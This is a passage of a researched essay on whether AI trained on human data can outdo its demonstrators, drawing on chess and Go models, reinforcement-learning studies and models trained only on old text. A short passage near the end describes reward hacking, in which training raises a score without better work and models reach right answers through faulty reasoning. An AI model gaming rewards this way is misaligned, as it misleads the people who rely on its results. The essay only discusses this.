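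Mistakes also matter more in chess than in most research. One blunder can lose a game in which every other move was sound, so a player gains hundreds of rating points just by no longer blundering. A scientist can write dozens of forgotten papers and still make a great contribution with one. Some research tasks are closer to chess, such as writing a long proof or a large program that fails if any step is wrong. Removing scattered errors should help a lot with those tasks.

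A rare insight can win the vote if the model can identify the people likely to have it. Suppose the 2% who find the best move are all strong players, and each game in the training data begins with the players' ratings. Given a high rating, the model predicts strong players' moves, and the best move may well win a vote among them. The equivalent for research would be a prompt that resembles the work of the best scientists. But the universities in Cole and Meyer's study could not predict which physicists would do work that others cited, and predicting this from text may be just as hard for a model.

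### What happens with stronger players

Maia, a set of nine chess models introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), inspired the experiment. Each model learned to predict the moves of Lichess players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 up to 1900. Each band supplied about 12 million games, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Maia receives the board position as input, unlike the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

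*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Maia's developers Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. It also says that every Maia plays above the level of its training games. The bots' public ratings on Lichess confirm this for the weakest model but not for the strongest. Maia 1100 is rated 1459 in blitz, a fast form of chess, about 300 points above the players it imitates. Maia 1900 is rated 1686, more than 200 points below the players it imitates.

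Between those two bands, the players' ratings rise by 800 points and the models' by only 227. If the models' ratings follow a straight line, a model would match its players at about 1580, near the cap at which the third model in the 2024 experiment failed. Since Maia has a different design, the failure was probably not just a limitation of one small network.

Strong players work out what happens after each candidate move, but a record of the game contains only the move they chose, which Maia has to predict without calculating. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested whether this lack of calculation explains the shortfall by adding a search that explored 50 continuations per move, guided by Maia's own predictions. The search raised Maia 1100's accuracy at predicting human moves from 51.1% to 51.3%, and Maia 1900's from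 53.2% to 54.3%, so calculation matters more for predicting stronger players. They also observed that Maia 1900 was clearly weaker than the players it learned from except in bullet chess, where people have hardly any time to think. Imitation had a similar limit in Go, where models trained on masters' games had not got past the middle of the expert range.

The best test of how much voting adds at a high level comes from Yiming Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million blitz games by players of all strengths, with the ratings stated at the start of each game. The researchers had it play people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, a level that only about one Lichess player in 250 reaches, three versions performed as follows:

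| How Allie chose its moves | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 2136 |
| Always the most probable move | 2260 |
| Searching about 50 continuations per move on average | 2528 |

Taking the vote closed about a third of the gap between Allie and its opponents, and search closed all of it. The search used predictions learned entirely from human games, including a prediction of who would win. This let Allie choose moves that led to wins over moves that were merely popular, which pure imitation cannot do. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on such a measure of success, can improve it further.

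Imitation works even less well for the very best players. Maia-3, a newer model that predicts 57.1% of human moves according to *Chessformer*, does not calculate either. *Matilda* (2026) describes a system that adds a chess engine's calculations to Maia-3. This reduced the prediction loss by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, by 11.9% for those between 2900 and 3000, and by 21.9% for those above 3000. Only 105 players were in the top group, so Maia-3 may have done badly partly because it was trained on so few games at that level. Both problems would affect a model learning from the best scientists, because their published papers leave out most of their thinking and there are few such scientists.

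### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. One is voting, which the paper calls *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model answers each question as the relevant specialist would, so it can be good at both cryptography and international law even though no single demonstrator was. In *skill generalization*, it combines what different specialists know to answer a question that none of them could.

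Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world to study the three separately. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that no language model could already know the answers. They then simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones, and had them write simple sentences about those beliefs. Finally, they trained language models on the sentences and tested how many true facts the models could complete.

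In the denoising test, every expert knew the same proportion of the facts and made random errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, the model got more than 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer. The wrong answers were spread over many names, as in the first chess position, so the right answer was usually the most common one even though only about 20% of the experts knew it. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

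To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a different mix of strengths. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, depending on the experiment. The researchers varied the number of experts and how closely the experts kept to topics they understood. At the strictest setting, an expert who was right about 90% of one topic and 10% of another would write down 90% of the facts on the first and 10% on the second. At the loosest setting, the same expert would write down 92% and 28%. Accuracy improved as experts kept more closely to their topics, and with enough experts it was almost perfect.

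Selection therefore works if the people who write most about a subject also know most about it. Scientific papers probably meet this condition better than internet forums. But on an open question, the specialists who write most may all share their field's mistaken assumption.

Selection could still make a model a much better researcher than any one person it learned from. Few people are good at all eight abilities that Shockley multiplied together, but a model could learn each one from different people. Thinking of a good problem may be an exception, since papers rarely record how their authors did it.

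The generalization test used questions that required two facts. One expert might know which town a novelist was born in, and another which country the town is in, but neither could say which country the novelist was born in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the individual facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer, then tested it on questions that needed facts from two experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, even though it had learned nearly all the individual facts. Adding reworded versions of the facts to the training data raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%.

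Of the three, only generalization can yield a result that no demonstrator could reach. With denoising, many demonstrators already give the right answer at least some of the time, and with selection, at least one specialist knows it. Combining findings from separate fields is part of research, but the questions in this test were easier than that work usually is. Each answer followed from two known facts, in a form the model had practised thousands of times, and someone else had chosen which facts to combine.

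Abreu and colleagues mention a fourth possibility, *skill discovery*, which their framework does not cover. Here a model would learn to do something that was neither in the demonstrations nor a combination of things that were. Imitation alone provides no signal of whether an attempt at a new skill has succeeded.

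## Reinforcement learning after imitation, from Go to language models

Reinforcement learning trains a model on whether its attempts succeed, which imitation does not. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned first by imitating people and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat one of the best players in the world. Language models are now also trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

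### How AlphaGo surpassed the players it imitated

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using 160,000 games from an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan on that server, and most were strong amateurs. In games it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

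The network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made every move by the winner slightly more probable and every move by the loser slightly less. Winners make bad moves too, so many of these adjustments were wrong. But bad moves are more common in lost games, and the errors averaged out over 1.28 million games. This stage took one day. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games, equivalent to a lead of at least 240 rating points.

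Silver and colleagues also trained a *value network* to estimate who will win from a given position. When trained on human games, the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game look alike and share one result. Its error was twice as large on new games as on the games it had trained on. The researchers therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which made the two errors almost equal.

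During a match, AlphaGo explores many possible continuations before each move. At every step it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the average result found so far after that move and

*u* ∝ *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *P* is the probability the imitation network assigns to the move, and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that people would consider and then shifts towards those that work. AlphaGo evaluates the position a continuation reaches by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a simpler network trained on human games finishes the game.

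Ratings for several versions of the program, at about five seconds a move, show what each part contributed:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 1517 |
| With search, judging positions by quick playouts | 2416 |
| With search, playouts and the value network | 2890 |
| The same program on many machines | 3140 |

The program Crazy Stone, which held a 6-dan rank on the same server, was rated 1929, so the imitation network alone was probably weaker than the players it had learned from. Search added about 900 points using only networks trained on human games. The value network, which depended on self-play, added almost 500 more. The version that ran on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui, rated 2908, by five games to none.

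The network trained by reinforcement learning was a stronger player than the imitation network, but AlphaGo's search worked better when it used the imitation network to suggest moves. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the professional players commentating. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's network estimated that a human would play the move with a probability of about one in 10,000. A majority vote of human players would not have chosen it, but AlphaGo could look ahead and estimate that it led to a win.

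AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games. It started with only the rules and played against itself, at first choosing moves at random. In each position, a search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and training taught the network to choose those moves, which improved later searches. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day.

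### Why language models need the head start

Self-play gives even a terrible Go player something to learn from, because one side wins every game. A program that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Language models therefore start from imitation, which makes sensible attempts likely enough that some succeed.

Developers then apply *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a verifier gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the effect of an attempt on training depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

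weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the successful attempt gets a weight of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable and those of the others less probable. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, which it most needs to learn from.

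Reinforcement learning can reinforce a rare correct step that a majority vote would discard. Suppose the model takes that step 2% of the time. About 15% of groups of eight attempts will include it, and each time training makes the step more probable, until it becomes the model's most likely choice. But if a solution needs three such steps in a row, and the verifier checks only the final answer, an attempt succeeds 8 times in a million (0.02³). Only about one group in 15,600 would then contain a success to reinforce.

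### What base models can already do

To find out whether a solution was already within a model's reach, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a success rate of 0.001 on a problem almost always fails on a single attempt, but over 1,000 attempts its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Averaged over many problems, pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k for a large *k* measures what share of the problems it can solve at all.

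Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, before reinforcement learning, a model might solve half the problems in a set on 20% of attempts and the other half on 2%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and reduces the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models were mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In one experiment they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems:

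| Problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New problems from the same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, a separate test | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The trained model was far more reliable but solved slightly fewer problems in total. In another comparison, on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

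A model could get AIME problems right by guessing, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a success rate of 0.001, which gives a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts, as calculated above. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, and read the working on the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. Of 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had missed.

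In these experiments, imitating a stronger model increased the number of problems the Qwen model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. A version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, did better than the base model at every value of *k*. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning.

This is strong evidence about short training runs on small models, but weaker evidence that the gains are superficial. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useless without a verifier, and with one it still needs about 1,000 attempts per success. Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a project has 20 steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole project has about a one in a million chance of succeeding. At 95% per step, the chance is 36%. Training can therefore bring a project within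 the model's practical reach even if the model could already do each step some of the time.

### Whether training adds abilities

Much of the disagreement comes from not knowing what a base model has already read. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories that took two to ten operations to solve. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was correct too. On stories in this range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On longer stories it also raised pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points, if the reinforcement learning problems were just beyond what the base model could do reliably. The largest gains disappeared when those problems were much too hard.

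They also varied how much of the base model's pre-training data consisted of a second kind of story, with different subject matter but the same underlying arithmetic. When these stories made up none or only 0.1% of the data, later reinforcement learning on them failed. At 1%, it worked even for stories requiring 20 operations, although the pre-training examples needed only two each. By analogy, reinforcement learning may be able to build on a research approach that appears in simple form in a few papers, but may fail with one that nobody has recorded.

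In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked directly for new methods arising from reinforcement learning and found none. They invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers and taught small models to work forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result, and working backwards suits those that ask for the starting number. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that knew only one method levelled off at 50 to 60% accuracy, and none of them invented the other method. The model that knew both rose above 95% because it learned which method to use for each problem. It also became better at carrying out the methods.

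Reinforcement learning produces new combinations of known skills more easily than new methods. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that reinforcement learning enabled models to solve problems with more numbers than any in training, using expressions with unfamiliar structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

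Training a model on separate skills often does not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems requiring a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) partly explains the difference between these results with its finding that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps much less with combined tasks. A research agent would therefore probably need rewards for whole projects, which are the hardest to obtain.

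Reinforcement learning might do more for agents that use tools, because they can gather information between steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using questions such as what nationality a film's director is, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions, the reinforcement-trained model 81, and a model trained to imitate expert searches 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the reinforcement-trained model gained only five questions over the base model and lost one, which could easily be chance. On mathematics problems that the training did not cover, these two models each solved three that the other missed. The advantage over imitation is more convincing, since the reinforcement-trained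 model solved nine search questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved.

Cai and colleagues obtained a much larger expansion by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 problems that the base models had never solved, 226 became solvable, while about 38 others stopped being solvable. However, some starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, although its developer, DeepSeek, had reported 86%. The test conditions may have cut its answers short, so part of the improvement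 could come from learning to finish within the limit.

Cai and colleagues' method also depends on a teacher who can write out the missing solution. Such a teacher is easy to find for a small model, but at the frontier of research no teacher knows the answer yet. The model would have to find a first success by itself, through more attempts, easier intermediate problems or partial rewards.

The newest evidence again mostly supports the sceptical view. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were never far beyond its ability.

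Du and colleagues also looked inside a similar model and found that short training mainly strengthened internal signals for formatting, such as step breaks and the markers around a final answer. Adding those signals to the base model raised its score from 5% to 19%, about the same as after training. Much of the early improvement therefore came from presenting answers in a form that the grader accepted. When they trained the model for 2,000 more steps, the share of answers that were correct regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%, so the longer run did improve the reasoning. *ProRL* (2025), a study from Nvidia, also found that prolonged training on varied tasks enabled a small model to solve some problems that its base model had failed at every attempt.

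The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning reliably makes a model succeed often at problems it used to solve only rarely. It can also extend the model's existing skills to longer problems and to problems that combine those skills in new ways, but it seldom produces a method the model lacked entirely. All of the experiments were far smaller than the training runs at leading companies, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are a better test of how much reinforcement learning can achieve.

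### What carries over to research

Silver and Sutton argue that AI should learn from experience because human data contains human errors that only contact with the world can correct. In their example, an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that keep learning on the job for years, with rewards based on measured consequences, such as error rates or energy use, instead of a rater's opinion. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

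Yue and colleagues recommend much the same thing. They suspect their models failed to discover new methods partly because the models got feedback only once, at the end of each attempt, and so couldn't try something, observe the result and revise.

Go and formal mathematics have exact rewards that take little time or compute to obtain. Research can have exact rewards too, but they often take a lot of time and resources to obtain. Suppose one way of choosing experiments succeeds 12% of the time and another succeeds 10% of the time. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 3,800 trials of each. AlphaGo played about 15 training games a second, so it could have completed both sets of trials in under nine minutes. A laboratory that runs ten large experiments at a time, each lasting a month, would need about 64 years.

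That calculation assumes that it is clear by the end of the month whether the experiment succeeded. But the value of a research direction often becomes clear only years later, after other people have built on it, and even then it is hard to tell which of the original decisions deserves the credit. AlphaGo's training did not have to solve this problem because mistakes in assigning credit averaged out over more than a million games.

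The part of AlphaGo that most resembles research taste is the value network, which judged positions long before the game ended. When trained on 160,000 human games, it memorized their results instead of learning to judge positions, so it needed 30 million separate games. The history of science is closer to the smaller collection, because papers in one field build on each other and share its eventual success or failure. Millions of papers therefore provide far fewer independent examples.

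A laboratory could reward an earlier signal than eventual success, such as a reviewer's score or an early citation count. But reinforcement learning also strengthens behavior that raises the reward without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Even in the arithmetic stories, some models reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue reduced this by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers, which they could do because they had generated every story from a known solution. An open research problem has no known solution to check the steps against.

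Reinforcement learning suits AI research better than most sciences, because a computer can score many AI research tasks within minutes or hours. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, or whether a change to the training method lowers a small model's loss. Reinforcement learning should work well on these tasks, even for ideas that most researchers would dismiss, as long as the model occasionally tries them. It is less suited to deciding which small-scale improvements will still help in a model a thousand times larger, because each exact answer requires a full-scale training run.

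## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

Training a model only on old text, like training it on an invented world, ensures that it has never read the answer to a question. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that a system able to do this would be artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already proposed testing AI on insights of this kind.

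A model that derived the theory from earlier text alone could not have copied it, because nobody had written it down yet. The model would have outdone everyone it learned from at research very few people can do, which is much harder than learning chess from 1000-rated players and then playing better than they do.

### Why not just disguise the discovery?

Describing a famous discovery to an existing model under false names would be far cheaper than training a new model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind. It gave an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the known facts. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions kept their real names, but only 48% of the time when arbitrary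 labels replaced them (guessing would give 50%). The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling history rather than judging the explanations.

The results for individual pairs make that less clear. The model picked relativity every time, even in disguise. But removing the names from two invented pairs cut its score from 83% to 25%, although it had no history of these to recall. Names also carry meaning, so the disguise removed some of what the model needed to reason with. A model trained only on text from before a discovery can read the problem in its original words.

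### What physicists knew in 1911

Einstein had started work on general relativity by 1911. In 1907 he had realized that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and that someone in a closed lift cannot tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor. In June 1911 he used this idea to calculate that the Sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct value. By then, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

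The model would still have to combine these. Newton's theory describes gravity with one number at each point in space. Einstein eventually replaced it with ten, which describe the curvature of space and time. He then spent years looking for the equations that relate them to matter. In the 1911 test, a model would therefore have to finish work that one person had begun and few others were pursuing. Its training data would also need to include German text, since Einstein's early papers on the subject were in German.

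In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model trained only on text from before general relativity could not have come up with the theory. Zahavy distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain a result. Language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, but Zahavy thinks they have no mechanism for abduction. General relativity required abduction because there was too little data to infer the theory from, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences if someone gave it those assumptions.

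Einstein had too little data to derive the theory directly from measurements, but a model might still learn to invent hypotheses, because old scientific texts contain many examples of people doing it. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and then found Neptune. But Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, later explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan that doesn't exist. A model that had learned how hypotheses usually succeed might well have proposed Vulcan too.

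### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, chose an earlier cutoff, which makes the test harder. Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text, nearly all from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a report in *Nature*, describes Hla's test. Hla gave the model observations that physicists could already make at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. For general relativity, Hla also supplied the thought experiment about the lift. The model's most interesting answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate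 quanta, but the model didn't add, as Einstein did, that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why dim violet light can free electrons when bright red light can't. Most of the model's other answers failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts.

The model had a lot of help:

- Hla trained it further on physics books. The version that *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* documents went through a set of pre-1900 physics texts five times.
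- Reinforcement learning then trained it to explain why 19th-century physics failed to account for certain observations. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one such version, lists the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the radiation from hot bodies.
- Hla saved that version at the point in training where its score on the physics evaluation peaked, which makes the score somewhat flattering.

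Physicists in 1900 had many measurements they could not explain, but only a few required new physics. Recognizing those few was part of the achievement, and someone who knew the outcome had already done this for the model. The standard version of the model was also trained on some text from after 1900, so Hla trained a stricter version.

The model's failure on general relativity is hard to interpret because it had already been given the lift thought experiment. In Zahavy's terms, that thought experiment is most of the jump, and the rest is largely deduction. Failing even with this help shows that the model is weak at physics, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have made the jump itself. The model could also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, about three pages, whereas Einstein's 1916 account of the finished theory takes more than 50.

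Hla has also trained a model on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to *GPT-1905*, this text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, so the model would be a fairer test of whether AI can take Einstein's first step.

### talkie-1930

The largest of these models that developers have described in detail is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but the tests they report are simpler.

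One test measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to talkie, in bits per byte of text. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte means that a 100-byte description is about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) less probable under the model. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The smaller rise for the 1930s and 1940s might mean that talkie could partly predict events of those decades. The test does not isolate forecasting, though, because talkie had accidentally learned some facts about those decades, and later events involve words that were rare or unknown in 1930.

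The programming test is more informative because Python did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on old text some examples of Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. They gave the same test to models of identical design trained on the modern web. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example.

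The best of these answers reversed a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that makes the correct change only 0.7% of the time has an even chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts.

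### What a failure would show

These models are tiny by current standards. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, which gives the following estimates:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
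| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model | 2019 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 used about 15 times as much computation as talkie and 700 times as much as Machina Mirabilis, and GPT-3 could not do research either. Suppose a sufficiently large model trained on old text could discover general relativity, but one the size of Machina Mirabilis would still fail 99% of the time. If no model trained on old text could discover it, however large, the small one would fail 100% of the time. Because these failure rates are so close, seeing the small model fail hardly changes the odds between the two possibilities.

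Old text is also worse training material because the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

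To see how much of talkie's weakness came from its training text, its developers trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The modern model did better on general tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language and arithmetic. The same kind of comparison would help with the 1911 test. If a model of the same size trained on modern physics textbooks still couldn't work through general relativity, the 1911 model's failure would show only that both were too small.

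A success would be much more informative, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data. Leaks can happen when an old book has a modern introduction or a library records the wrong date. An earlier, smaller version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a systematic check for leaks that uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after a model's cutoff reveal a leak. Because a modern model selected the events, the check favours well-known ones. It could easily miss a footnote that mentions curved space, which might be enough to spoil the 1911 test.

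Fine-tuning can bring in modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to answer questions, but then had Anthropic's Claude models grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model that matched the first ChatGPT. *Chronologic* (2026), a September benchmark of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie. Of the models whose probabilities it compared, talkie was the best at recognizing authentic answers from the period. But in another part of the benchmark, the conversational version scored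 only 22.6 on questions of historical knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models that have certainly not read the answer are therefore far less capable than those that might have. Testing models on open problems avoids this trade-off because no model can have read the solutions, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 are tests of this kind.

### Whether a fixed model can build new knowledge

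Einstein took eight years to get from imagining a falling person in 1907 to finishing general relativity in 1915, and he had to learn a branch of geometry that was new to him. By the end, he could think about problems that he could not have formulated at the start. In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis called this kind of learning "almost a defining feature" of general intelligence. A language model's weights, however, usually stay the same while it works.

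In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning. His example is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random weights and improving as it changes them over a million rounds of practice. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the program's moves throughout this practice, and its own weights are then fixed. It may be able to play as the program did at any stage it was trained on. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to work out how more practice would change the program's weights, using only the temporary calculations it makes while choosing a move.

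Predicting people who learn would in principle require modelling how they learn. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program and identify the learning procedure. A real transformer can represent only a much narrower range of procedures, and training finds whichever of them comes closest. Byrnes therefore does not expect training to produce a working copy of how people learn.

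The argument is that a model can imitate someone who has spent a month studying an established branch of mathematics, because many people who know the subject have written about it. But it cannot imitate the learning itself, which it would need to do to imitate someone who spends years creating a new field. In Byrnes's thought experiment, human geniuses sealed in a data centre for a century develop whole new sciences. Byrnes thinks language models with fixed weights would not.

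The most common objection is that models can learn from their context, the text they are processing, and that this context keeps getting longer. Byrnes agrees that this can reproduce a small amount of learning, but doubts that a model with a textbook on an entirely unfamiliar science in its context could criticize the field and build on it. Reasoning at length before answering would not help either, since the model's weights would stay the same.

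Talkie's programming test is a small version of this thought experiment, because the model had to learn an unfamiliar subject from its context. It only adapted the examples, which fits Byrnes's prediction. But talkie received a few functions instead of a textbook, and it is too weak for its results to show what a frontier model could do.

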